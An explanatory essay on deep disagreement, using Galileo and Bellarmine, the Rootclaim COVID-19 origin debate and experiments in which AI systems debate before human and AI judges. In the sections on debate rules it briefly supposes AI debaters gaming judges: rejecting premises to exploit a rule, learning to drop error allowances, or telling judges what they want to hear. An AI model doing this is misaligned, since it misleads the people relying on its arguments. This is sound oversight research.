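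Paul Boghossian answered Rorty in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006) by pointing out that Bellarmine used his eyes to read the Bible, logic to work out what it implied, and past experience to expect the same words on the page tomorrow. Bellarmine therefore already relied on observation, deduction and induction, as Galileo did. He could add revelation as a basic source that outranks observation about the heavens, but he would need a reason for treating the heavens differently, since he also used his eyes to see that the Sun was shining. Without one, the distinction is arbitrary. If instead he had ordinary evidence that the Bible is the word of God, he shared Galileo's standards and just held a surprising theory.

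Boghossian repeats a legend that Bellarmine refused to look through the telescope, but his argument doesn't depend on it. A more serious problem, which MacFarlane raises in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Bayes*, is that basic sources of evidence conflict all the time, as when someone sees a thing that past experience suggests is impossible. Each source justifies a belief only provisionally, and people have to balance them. Someone who trusts revelation as well as observation can coherently ask for more observations before accepting a conclusion that contradicts the Bible. The balance also depends on the person's initial confidence in each source.

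Vanrie and Van Dyck argue that the two men differed over which source had authority on the question of the Earth's motion. Both largely accepted two rules. Galileo's rule of prudence puts observation and reasoning first wherever they can settle a matter, and Bellarmine's rule of consensus puts the inspired reading first in matters of faith. Neither rule determines which kind of question the Earth's motion is. On this account, Galileo denied that the scriptural passages were evidence about the Earth's motion at all, and Bellarmine denied that the telescope gave any grounds for Copernicus's theory. Neither was claiming that the other's evidence was merely too weak. Vanrie and Van Dyck conclude that the two approaches were equally rational.

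That conclusion seems a little too strong. Bellarmine had agreed to reread Scripture if he was given a demonstration, so astronomy could in principle have changed his mind. He doubted that astronomers would ever produce one, but that was partly a prediction about astronomy and could have turned out wrong. Vanrie and Van Dyck reply that later astronomical evidence would count only for someone who already accepted Galileo's way of proceeding. Bellarmine did not say whether a demonstration had to exclude every alternative or only leave competent astronomers without serious doubt. If it had to exclude every alternative, Vanrie and Van Dyck are right, because a determined follower of Tycho could always have invented extra motions for the stars. If it only had to remove serious doubt, astronomers did eventually have one.

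### Epistemic circularity

An argument is epistemically circular if it defends a source of evidence by relying on that same source. For example, someone might test their eyesight by reading a chart, then look at the chart again to check that they read it correctly. There may be no other way to defend the most basic sources. A person who doubts all observation will not be persuaded by a record of successful observations, because someone had to observe the successes.

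Bellarmine relied on the inspired reading of Scripture. If Galileo had asked why he should trust that reading on astronomy, Bellarmine would have answered that the Holy Spirit speaks through Scripture and guided the Fathers. This answer is circular, because he knew it from Scripture and from the Church that interprets it. His remark about Solomon is more directly circular, because he uses a verse of Scripture as evidence that nobody will ever prove that verse wrong.

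Galileo also reasoned in a circle, though less obviously. The dispute was over whether astronomers could discover the true arrangement of the heavens or only find convenient ways to calculate. Galileo was confident that they could discover it, because new observations were making Copernicus's position look "truer and truer". But this counts as progress towards the truth only if astronomical methods can reach it, which was the point in dispute. After reading Bellarmine's letter, Galileo accused his opponents of begging the question by citing Scripture against astronomy when astronomy had put the meaning of Scripture in doubt. As Vanrie and Van Dyck observe, Bellarmine could have made the same complaint about Galileo.

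Popa (2022), in *On the rational resolution of (deep) disagreements*, doubts that people often argue in such circles. In an example he takes from the philosopher Michael Lynch, Cain dates the Earth from fossils and Abel dates it from a holy book. They disagree only about how to find the age of the Earth, not about induction in general. If either has to defend his method, he will appeal to another principle, and if he has to defend that, to yet another. The discussion might never end, but it need not return to where it began. Basic sources can also support each other, as when someone trusts an expert's testimony about induction.

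In 1609 Galileo took Venetian senators up a bell tower and showed them ships through his telescope two hours before they could see them with the naked eye. When the ships arrived, the senators could confirm what they had seen without relying on the telescope. People had no such independent check for the planets, so they had to assume that an instrument that was reliable for ships was also reliable for Jupiter. This was an ordinary gap in the evidence, and repeated observation narrowed it. Galileo and Bellarmine's dispute about Scripture was harder to settle because neither accepted an outside check on whether the verses were about astronomy.

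Boghossian thinks people are entitled to use the standards they already have, without first proving them correct, until they meet rival standards whose record is impressive enough to raise doubts. This lets Galileo and Bellarmine each keep using his own standards, but it doesn't help a judge who has to choose between them.

### Fogelin's argument and the replies

Fogelin's view, that argument cannot settle deep disagreements, would explain why the two men got nowhere. He starts from a couple deciding which shop to visit first. One wants to buy the fish last, and the other replies that the ice cream would melt. They can argue like this because both know the local roads and prefer their fish fresh and their ice cream frozen, though neither mentions it. Fogelin's argument from such cases comes to this:

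1. People can settle a disagreement by argument only if they share a background of beliefs and preferences, along with procedures for resolving disagreements.
2. In a deep disagreement they lack this background.
3. Therefore argument cannot settle a deep disagreement.

Fogelin gives abortion as an example. People can agree on when a fetus has a heartbeat and that human life is sacred, and still disagree about the fetus's moral status. He finds a whole system of beliefs and ways of living behind each view. He concludes, quoting Wittgenstein, that "at the end of reasons comes persuasion".

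Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, disputes the first premise. He thinks shared beliefs mostly come from argument and need not all be there at the start. People who disagree deeply can still find weaknesses in each other's views and in their own, and move closer over time, so a disagreement that nobody can resolve now may become resolvable later. This describes the long history of Copernicus's system well. But a debate has to end, and Lugg gives the judge no way to tell a disagreement that needs more time from one that will never be resolved.

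Richard Feldman says in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking* that both sides can suspend judgement, which he counts as a rational resolution. The issue remains unsettled, but the two sides no longer hold different beliefs about it. *Deep Disagreements and Rational Resolution* (Matheson 2021) defends a related position, the Equal Weight View, on which people should give the opinion of an epistemic peer (someone equally well placed to judge) as much weight as their own.

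Neither proposal would have been neutral in 1615. Suspending judgement is close to what Galileo wanted when he asked the Church not to commit Scripture to either answer yet, whereas Bellarmine's rule in cases of doubt was to keep the traditional reading. The two men also could not agree on who was a peer without first agreeing whether the question belonged to astronomy or theology.

Phillips (2008), in *Investigating the Shared Background Required for Argument*, holds that people need to share some word meanings and a commitment to certain procedures for arguing, but don't need to share any beliefs about the topic. They can supply missing knowledge as they argue, as when a palaeobiologist explains enough for a layperson to follow her reasoning. Phillips adds that a good argument may weaken a belief long before it overturns it, so a lack of immediate agreement doesn't prove that the argument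 failed. Galileo and Bellarmine shared far more than this minimum. They understood each other, answered objections and cited the same authorities. But they had no agreed way to decide which field the question belonged to, and Bellarmine's side had the power to ban books.

Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, finds two arguments in Fogelin's short paper: that deep disagreements involve special propositions that are beyond argument, and that the parties have too little common ground to reason from. Feldman's reply addresses the first. Henderson objects that Feldman's kind of resolution is weaker than the one Fogelin had in mind, since two people can both suspend judgement without gaining any common ground. The second argument fits the 1615 dispute better. Galileo and Bellarmine both gave reasons for their rules about evidence, so the rules were not beyond argument, but neither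 gave reasons the other would accept.

Popa thinks disputants should reformulate their question, through argument, until a fact they both recognise can decide it. Astronomers had already done this with Venus. They could not tell by looking whether Ptolemy's whole system was right, but they could see whether Venus shows a full set of phases. It does, and this persuaded people on both sides that Venus circles the Sun. In 1615 no observation could settle in the same way whether the Earth moves. The most promising test was whether the stars shift over the year, but no instrument could detect the shift. Disputants who use Popa's method may therefore know what to look for and still have to wait a century for someone to find it.

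### Defeat by the loser's own standards

Alasdair MacIntyre described another way such a dispute can end, first in a 1977 essay on "epistemological crises" and then in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988). He wrote about traditions, meaning communities that carry on an inquiry over generations with their own standards of success. A tradition enters a crisis when it stops making progress by those standards. Its members keep running into the same problems, and their attempted solutions create new ones. If they can't resolve the crisis themselves, they may learn a rival tradition from the inside and find that it solves their problems and explains why they got stuck. They then have good reason, by their own standards, to admit that the rival is better, without needing a standpoint outside both traditions.

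MacIntyre used Galileo as an example of someone who made sense of his predecessors' failures. Astronomers before Galileo had systems that fitted the planets' motions reasonably well but conflicted with their physics, and many had concluded that astronomy could only predict planetary positions, not explain how the heavens really worked. According to MacIntyre, Galileo's work let people assess all this earlier work by common standards for the first time.

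MacIntyre's account describes the next two centuries better than it describes 1615. Bellarmine's theology was not in crisis by its own standards, so he lacked the kind of reason to give way that MacIntyre describes. The Church did eventually change its position. In 1758 its list of forbidden books dropped the general ban on works teaching that the Earth moves, and in 1820 the Inquisition let Giuseppe Settele, a professor in Rome, publish a textbook that taught this as fact. Catholic scholars could accept the change and still believe in Scripture by reinterpreting the relevant passages, as Bellarmine had conceded they would have to if the Earth's motion were proved.

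### A rule for debates

MacIntyre's account suggests that a point in an AI debate should count only if it rests on premises the opponent accepts. Each debater would list the premises of each point, the opponent would accept or reject them, and the judge would decide whether the conclusion follows. The judge wouldn't have to decide whether the telescope or the Bible is the better source of evidence. Hitchcock (2020), in *Deep disagreement as intellectual colonialism*, also recommends arguing from an opponent's own commitments, but for a different reason. He thinks nobody can ever know that they have run out of arguments, so nobody is justified in declaring a disagreement deep and turning to mere persuasion.

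Suppose Alice argues that the Earth moves, using only what Galileo could have said in 1615, and Bob argues Bellarmine's side.

| Point | Does the opponent accept the premises? |
|---|---|
| Alice: Venus shows a full set of phases, so it circles the Sun. | Yes. Astronomers whom Bob trusts have confirmed the phases. |
| Alice: New discoveries keep favouring Copernicus, so his system is probably true. | No. Bob doesn't think this kind of progress is a sign of truth. |
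| Bob: The Fathers read the passages literally, so the Sun moves. | No. Alice limits the Fathers' authority to faith and morals. |
| Bob: We see the Sun move and feel the Earth at rest. | No. Alice says we would see and feel the same on a moving Earth. |
| Bob: Nobody has demonstrated that the Earth moves. | Yes. Alice admits this. |

Alice's evidence from Venus refutes the usual version of Ptolemy's system, but Bob can adopt Tycho's and keep the Earth still. Bob is right that Alice has not demonstrated that the Earth moves. The judge therefore cannot decide whether it does. Giving Bob the win because Alice has not proved her case would make the traditional reading the default, which is what they disagree about. The judge could give a clear verdict on a narrower question, such as whether anyone had demonstrated that the Earth moves, which Bob would win, or whether Ptolemy was right about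 Venus, which Alice would win.

A debater could abuse the rule by rejecting every premise that might hurt their case. The judge can reduce this by holding debaters to whatever they have relied on themselves. Alice might first ask Bob what would count as a true demonstration. If he says it must rule out every alternative, she can point out that his own appeal to what people see and feel doesn't rule out a moving Earth. He would then have to lower his standard or drop the appeal.

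The rule doesn't correct mistakes that both sides share. Galileo was willing to defer to Scripture on whether the stars are alive. A debater could therefore win a debate on that question by quoting the accepted interpretation correctly, without any astronomical evidence. Two copies of one AI model are likely to share many premises, so a judge using this rule would have to treat their agreement as weak evidence of truth.

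The rule also discourages new standards of evidence. Galileo's idea that steady progress in a field is a sign of truth went beyond what anyone at the time meant by a demonstration, and Vanrie and Van Dyck call it "totally unprecedented". Scientists now rely on it constantly. Under this rule, the judge would have given him no credit for it, and a debater trained on such verdicts would learn not to bring it up. The judge could let Alice argue for the idea as a separate question, but she would again need premises that Bob accepts, and in 1615 she could have cited only a few years of discoveries.

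## The Rootclaim debate on the origin of COVID-19: judges and rival probability estimates

The two sides in a public debate about where COVID-19 came from had much more in common than Galileo and Bellarmine, who could not agree on whether Scripture was evidence about the heavens. Both sides argued from case records, maps and virus genomes, and both gave their conclusions as probabilities. Their estimates still differed by many orders of magnitude, largely because they disagreed about how strongly each observation supported either answer.

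### The wager and the verdict

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim to apply probability theory to disputed public questions. Rootclaim's *What is the source of COVID-19 (SARS-CoV-2)?* (2020) put the chance that the virus escaped from a laboratory at 89%. Wilf offers to bet $100,000 on such conclusions. If no future event can settle the bet, judges decide it after a debate. Rootclaim says the aim is to show that probabilistic reasoning beats ordinary human reasoning about the same evidence.

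In *Practically-A-Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2024) tells how Peter Miller, a physics student and programmer, took up the offer. Both men put up $100,000, a large part of what Miller owned. They advertised for judges on a forum for Alexander's readers and agreed on Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician who had worked on viruses. Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The debate lasted about fifteen hours over three video sessions, on the early cases, the virus's genes and how to combine the evidence. In each session both sides presented their arguments, then took questions from the judges and each other. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, stood in for Wilf in the session on genes.

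Miller argued that the virus passed from animals to people at the Huanan Seafood Market in Wuhan. The first five confirmed patients were vendors there, and positive samples clustered near the stalls that sold wildlife, including raccoon dogs. Wilf and Deigin argued that the virus came from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a leading centre of coronavirus research. In 2018 the institute had joined a grant proposal to give bat coronaviruses a furin cleavage site, which helps a virus infect human airways. The COVID-19 virus has such a site, in an insertion of twelve genetic letters, and none of its known close relatives does. Miller answered that the funder had rejected the proposal, that the institute's published lists contained no virus similar enough to have been the starting point, and that no engineer would have chosen such an odd design.

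Both judges ruled for Miller in separate decisions. Van Treuren accepted that the institute was doing research of this general kind and had unpublished samples, but he saw no credible evidence that it had a suitable virus. He would have put the chance at one in a thousand, but raised it to one in a hundred because he found it odd that the institute had not shared its database. Both judges included a probability calculation but gave it little weight. Stansifer wrote that he was "not convinced that this Bayesian calculation is even an appropriate way" to estimate the odds, and that he included one only because he had criticised Rootclaim's. Van Treuren thought such methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity", since people still use intuition to choose the data and the values.

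The ruling decided the bet, but official bodies still disagree about the origin. In June 2025 the World Health Organization's advisory group on new pathogens concluded that the available evidence mostly pointed to an animal origin. It could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not shared the records it needed. In January 2025 the CIA had said, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as established fact. The *Times of Oman* article *White House reignites COVID lab-leak debate* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House accused Anthony Fauci, the former chief medical adviser, of pushing a "preferred narrative" of natural origin. Scientists mostly lean toward a natural origin, with an average estimate of 77%, against 21% for a laboratory accident, in a Global Catastrophic Risk Institute survey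 of 168 experts. In March 2026, Wikipedia's article *COVID-19 lab leak theory* still described the original source as unclear.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule tells people how to change their odds when they learn something new:

*odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the observation if the virus leaked ÷ chance of the observation if it came from animals)*

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If an observation is four times as likely after a leak, odds of 1:2 on a leak become 4:2, or 2:1. An observation equally likely either way leaves the odds unchanged.

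The rule doesn't supply the likelihood ratios. Suppose Alice and Bob both start at even odds and accept the same three facts. The ratios below are invented, and all the odds are for a leak against a natural origin.

| Observation | Alice's ratio | Alice's odds afterwards | Bob's ratio | Bob's odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 1:1 (50%) | – | 1:1 (50%) |
| The first known cases were at the market | 1:2 | 1:2 (33%) | 1:100 | 1:100 (1%) |
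| Nobody found an infected animal | 4:1 | 2:1 (67%) | 1:1 | 1:100 (1%) |
| The virus has an unusual insertion | 20:1 | 40:1 (98%) | 5:1 | 1:20 (5%) |

Alice thinks a crowded market is a likely place for any outbreak to come to light, while Bob thinks a leaked virus could have turned up anywhere. Alice thinks investigators would have found an infected animal if there had been one. Bob replies that officials killed the market's animals without testing the raccoon dogs. Both apply the rule correctly, yet every fact moves them further apart, even the insertion, which both count in favour of a leak.

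### Six estimates from the same evidence

Alexander collected estimates from Wilf, Miller, the two judges, himself and Daniel Filan, who had also watched the debate. The starting odds compare how often a natural pandemic would begin in Wuhan with how often the institute would cause one if it were working on such a virus. Other factors then adjust the odds for whether the institute was doing that work.

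| | Starting odds, leak : natural | Ratio for the first cases being at the market | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilf | 80:1 | 1:2 | 530:1 for a leak |
| Alexander | 16:1 | 1:500 | 17:1 for a natural origin |
| Filan | 5:1 | 1:330 | 25:1 for a natural origin |
| Van Treuren | 165:1 | 1:1,000 | 290:1 for a natural origin |
| Stansifer | 128:1 | 1:2,000 | 1,300:1 for a natural origin |
| Miller | 4:1 | 1:4,000 | about 5 × 10²⁰:1 for a natural origin |

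The highest and lowest estimates differ by 23 orders of magnitude, but Miller didn't believe his figure. In *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* (2024), Alexander apologised for presenting it as Miller's real estimate. Wilf had mentioned odds of 700 million to one during the debate to show what the odds would be without any allowance for human error, and Miller had answered with a deliberately absurd number. Wilf later asked Alexander to use his more cautious figures, but Miller had never worked out any. Without Miller's figure, the estimates still differ by a factor of about 700,000.

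Much of that gap comes from disagreement over the market. Wilf and Stansifer gave similar starting odds, and both counted the insertion as 20:1 for a leak, but they differed by a factor of 1,000 over the first cases. With Wilf's ratio of 1:2 for the first cases and no other changes, Stansifer's final odds would have been about 1.3:1 for a natural origin, Van Treuren's 1.8:1 for a leak, and Alexander's 15:1 for a leak. How to weigh the first cases was therefore a crux of the debate, a narrower question whose answer would change people's minds on the main one.

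Other analysts have confidently reached the opposite conclusion. In *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19 using Spatiotemporal and Zoonotic Data* (2025), the economist Andrew Levin multiplied four ratios (2.3, 20, 27 and 12) to get odds of 14,900:1 for a leak. The last ratio is for the pattern of cases among the market's vendors, so Levin counts part of the market evidence in favour of a leak.

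### How surprising was the market?

Miller argued that about one in 10,000 of Wuhan's people worked at the Huanan market, so a leaked virus had about a one in 10,000 chance of first turning up there. Wilf replied that this treats the market as a random place, when it had about 10,000 visitors a day, poor ventilation and cold, wet surfaces on which the virus could survive. While China was otherwise free of COVID-19, several new outbreaks began at seafood markets, including a large one in Beijing. Miller blamed imported frozen fish for those outbreaks, but Wilf answered that frozen fish goes to many kinds of places and asked why the outbreaks kept starting at markets. Miller also argued that cases at the Huanan market had doubled every three and a half days, as they did elsewhere, so nothing about the place had made the virus spread faster.

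Wilf also pointed out that one in 10,000 is only one of the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio. It has to be divided by the chance that a natural outbreak would start at that market, which he put below 3% because animals can also infect people at farms and restaurants. He thought it overconfident to put the corresponding chance for a leak below 1%. On those figures, the location of the first cases favours a natural origin by at most 3:1.

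Alexander accepted part of this. He started at 10,000:1 and divided by four, because the market offered perhaps a quarter of the city's opportunities for an animal to infect someone. He then divided by five as a rough allowance for how firmly Wilf disagreed, and got 500:1. People could investigate the market's share of those opportunities, but the five is a guess about how much to trust an opponent, and another careful person might have used two or fifty.

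Wilf argued that very strong evidence on both sides probably means one of the calculations is wrong. If one fact really favoured a leak by 10,000:1 and another really favoured a natural origin by 10,000:1, something very improbable would have happened whichever answer was true. Alexander found this convincing and lowered some of his own figures. He also noted that anyone who examines fifty features of a virus should expect to find a one-in-fifty coincidence by chance.

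### Allowing for mistakes in the calculation

Wilf gave the example of a DNA match that only one innocent person in a billion should produce. A jury shouldn't treat this as odds of a billion to one, because the chance that the laboratory made a mistake or that someone framed the defendant is far higher than one in a billion. He had tried to allow for such errors in his own figures. For example, he could have argued that a natural origin for the insertion was a one-in-a-million event, but he counted it as only 20:1.

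Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results*, complained that he had lost the debate because of this caution. When the judges could not decide between the two sides, he wrote, their result was "some average of the two", and Miller's figures were much more extreme. The judges denied relying on the numbers alone, so this probably doesn't explain the verdict, but combining figures this way does put the more cautious debater at a disadvantage. Suppose Alice and Bob each have evidence that favours their own side by 1,000:1 at face value. If Alice reduces her figure to 20:1 to allow for her own mistakes and Bob leaves his alone, a judge who multiplies the two will favour Bob by 50:1. An AI system trained on such verdicts would learn never to make this allowance. To prevent this, the judge could ask both debaters for their figures at face value and then apply the same allowance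 to each.

It is also unclear how large the allowance should be. Alexander imagines listing a hundred ways in which the Sun might fail to rise tomorrow. Each is absurdly unlikely, but a person who modestly gives each one a 1% chance ends up with only a 37% chance of a sunrise. A debater can make the opposite mistake by multiplying factors that are connected. For example, suppose an engineer had a one in ten chance of choosing one odd feature of the insertion and a one in twenty chance of choosing another. Multiplying these gives one in 200, but an engineer deliberately trying out unusual designs could easily have chosen both.

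### Which data to trust

The sides also disagreed about whether the map of early cases was reliable. Wilf argued that doctors found cases at the market because that was where they were looking. Miller replied that doctors only began to look for market links on 30 December, after the earliest cases had come in. The physicist Michael Weissman continues the dispute in *An Article in Science on Wet-Market Covid Origins is Unreliable* (2026), where he attacks an influential 2022 paper based on the same map and argues that the virus reached people earlier and elsewhere. He had earlier noted that patients with no known link to the market lived closer to it than patients with one. He expected the reverse if the outbreak had started there, since the virus would have needed more steps to reach people without a link. Alexander answered that vendors could have infected people in nearby restaurants, while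 shoppers came from all over the city.

Testimony was just as hard to weigh. A British man living in Wuhan said he had caught COVID-19 in November, before the first market case. Alexander did not believe him, because the man had given reporters conflicting accounts of how he learned he had had it and how long he was in hospital. Wilf complained of a double standard, because Miller's side trusted what Wilf called an anonymous interview when it changed the date of another patient's illness from 8 to 16 December. Alexander replied that two hospital doctors and the published records supported the later date.

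Both sides accepted a report by investigators working with the World Health Organization but could still disagree about what it showed. The investigators reviewed 92 people who had fallen ill in the two months before the first confirmed case and concluded that none had had COVID-19. They tested blood from 67 of them and found no antibodies. But they took the samples more than a year after the illnesses, when antibodies could have faded, and they wrote that earlier spread remained possible.

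### What the convergence theorems require

People who disagree about evidence often expect to agree once there is enough of it, and some theorems seem to support this. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two people who keep seeing the same observations will eventually make almost identical predictions about the rest. The main condition is that their priors, the probabilities they assign before seeing any observations, give zero probability to the same events.

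An imaginary test shows how this can fail. Suppose laboratories can test thousands of old samples. Alice expects 80% to be positive if the virus leaked and 20% if it came from animals. Bob expects the reverse. Both start at even odds, and 80% of the samples turn out positive. Alice becomes almost certain of a leak, while Bob becomes almost certain of a natural origin. Both now give every further sample an 80% chance of being positive, so more testing will never settle their disagreement about what the results show.

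The theorem's condition holds for the test results but not for the origin. Alice initially gave a 50% chance to "the virus leaked and 80% of samples will be positive", and Bob gave this no chance. Allowing a 1% chance that the other is right about the test doesn't help much. They would then agree on what is possible, but the samples still couldn't show which of them understands the test, so Alice would end up 99% confident of a leak and Bob 99% confident of a natural origin. The theorem guarantees agreement about future observations, which settles the origin only if those observations would eventually reveal it. It also describes the long run, whereas the debate was about one event and a limited set of records.

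Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if each person has seen different evidence. The theorem does not need a long run. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. The Rootclaim debate came reasonably close to this condition, with fifteen hours of public argument.

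Alice and Bob don't have a common prior, even though both started at 50% in the earlier table. The theorem requires them to agree on the probability of every combination of origin and evidence, so if they disagree about how strongly an observation supports an origin, their priors differ. Suppose both thought that a natural outbreak had a 20% chance of first appearing at the market. Alice's ratio of 1:2 then implies that a leaked virus had a 10% chance of first appearing there, and Bob's ratio of 1:100 implies 0.2%. Since both gave a leak a 50% chance before seeing any evidence, Alice gave a 5% chance to a leak that first appears at the market, and Bob gave it 0.1%.

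### Judging without an answer key

The two judges could still rule, partly because they only had to say which answer was more likely. Their final odds differed by a factor of more than four, but this didn't affect the result. Much of the debate was also about narrower claims they could test by questioning both sides, such as the date someone fell ill, and Alexander thought this questioning discredited Wilf's evidence. On the central question of the market, they had to choose a likelihood ratio themselves. With Wilf's ratio, their own calculations would have given nearly even odds.

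Miller's skill may also have affected the verdict. He seemed to remember every study and had slides ready for almost any objection. In closing, Wilf said that Miller "probably knows the best in the world on origins at this point". Nobody can tell from one debate how much of the verdict was due to the evidence and how much to the presenter. Self-play reduces this problem in AI debate, although one side may still be easier to argue.

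Alexander's confidence in a natural origin rose from about 50% to 90%. Wilf did not change his mind, and Rootclaim now puts the chance of a lab leak at 94%. It blames its loss on mistakes in setting up the debate, but admits that "there is no way to prove who is right". Its default rules now require a written debate before the live one, with the judges commenting after each round. Debaters would learn early what the judges find convincing, and could use this to address the judges' doubts or simply to tell them what they want to hear.

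Because nobody knows the right answer, the verdict is almost no evidence of how accurate such debates are. Two judges tossing coins would both have chosen Miller a quarter of the time. Researchers can measure accuracy when they have an answer key, as in experiments where AI systems debate factual claims about COVID-19. Alexander observes that nobody could find good judges for a debate about whether the Earth is flat, because anyone still undecided would have very strange judgement. So a wager like Wilf's works only on a question that sensible people have not yet settled.

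Alexander suggested a way to test Wilf's method without knowing the right answers. Wilf could train five people in it, have each estimate the same probabilities independently, and see whether they agree. If their estimates differed as much as the six in the table, the method would be too unreliable to settle anything. If they agreed, it might be because they had learned to reason well or only because they had adopted Wilf's opinions, such as his view of seafood markets.

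## AI debates before judges with opposed beliefs

The Rootclaim wager had no answer key, so there were no agreed answers to treat as correct. When researchers have an answer key, they can recruit judges who start with opposite beliefs and count how many are right before and after a debate. Two teams have done this with human judges, and the judges became more accurate in both experiments.

### COVID-19 claims before believers and sceptics

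Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones and that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients. The claims came from a dataset whose makers had checked each one against journal articles and labelled it true or false. The team surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views about the pandemic, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work.

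In each session, a judge said whether a claim was true, talked to the AI for three rounds, and then answered again. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides and the judge could question either. In consultancy, the usual baseline for debate, one copy argued for an assigned answer that was correct about half the time. Each format had 448 sessions.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's lead at the end |
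|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

The 4.7-point lead among sceptics was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Its lead over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made their judgments worse. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to judges who had started out right, mainstream judges were still right at the end in only 39.5% of sessions, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Perhaps people who distrust official advice are also warier of a confident AI adviser, but the team didn't test this.

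Some of debate's ten-point lead over consultancy could come from the order of the sessions and the choice of judges. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the team then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. They began their sessions only slightly more accurate than the full group, so they don't seem to have known much more about COVID-19, but careful people may gain more from any discussion.

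Rahman and colleagues also tried AI judges, giving GPT-4o the age, politics, religion and COVID-19 beliefs of the human judges. These persona judges were right in 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. GPT-4o without a persona was right in 69.8%, about the same as the humans. The team takes this as a sign that AI judges with personas could supervise other AI systems.

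The experiment is much weaker evidence about how real sceptics respond to debate. The persona judges gave the same verdict as the people they were imitating in 66.1% of debates, and GPT-4o without a persona did so in 67.9%. The people were right 70.1% of the time and the persona judges 78.5%, so they would agree in about 61% of debates even if their mistakes were unrelated. The personas therefore made the model more accurate without making its verdicts more like those of the people it was imitating.

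### Debates about unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues chose topics on which most people have only weak opinions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft. Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they have not. The team called those who chose the true statement "grounded" and the rest "erroneous". Participants then chose between two specific statements on the same topic, read a debate about them and chose again.

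In one debate, one AI defended the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and another defended the false statement that the country had funded research into such flights and lost interest. Each debater had to argue from one coherent general stance, so the second also had to deny that supersonic airliners worked. It argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The first pointed to Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976.

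The team collected 507 human judgements across five versions of the experiment, but the main result comes from 92 of them. In debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), with nineteen people switching from the wrong statement to the right one and four switching the other way. In consultancy, with 80 people, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

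The sixteen-point gain probably overstates how much debate helps. The 92 judges happened to start well below 50%, which left them more room to improve, and their final accuracy was not clearly better than chance (95% confidence interval about 47% to 67%). In two other versions, people read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which is still a useful gain of about ten points. Among the original 92, the erroneous judges improved most, from 20.0% to 44.4%, although most of them were still wrong at the end.

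Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one. After the debate about the 1970s ban, for example, they had to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Someone who learned from the debate that Concorde carried passengers should get this right, but someone who only noticed which debater sounded better would have to guess. These judges scored 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the question they answered before the debate. The p-value was 1.0 after correction for the number of tests the team ran, so this is very weak evidence that the learning transferred. The team points out that the final score was almost the same as for people who answered about the debated statement. But the uncertainty on that comparison ranges from 13 points worse to 15 points better, which is consistent with a lot of transfer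 or almost none.

AI judges did not show the same steady improvement. Without an assigned belief, most could already answer many of the questions correctly. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

To create AI judges that started out wrong, the team told models to hold a false general belief. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 slightly further towards whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions told each judge both to answer from its assigned perspective and to revise that perspective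 if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction.

### Juries and votes

Using several judges seems a sensible guard against one judge's bias, but majority voting strengthens whatever tendency the judges already have toward right or wrong answers. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, shows this for judges who make their mistakes independently. If three judges are each right 60% of the time, the chance that at least two are right is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. With nine judges, a majority is right 73% of the time. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority is right 35% of the time with three judges and only 27% with nine.

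Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counting their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65.3%, the best result for human judges in the experiment. Groups made up mostly of erroneous judges improved from 19.4% to 41.7% but were still wrong more often than right. Discussing the debate with each other made people more confident but left their accuracy at about 62–63%.

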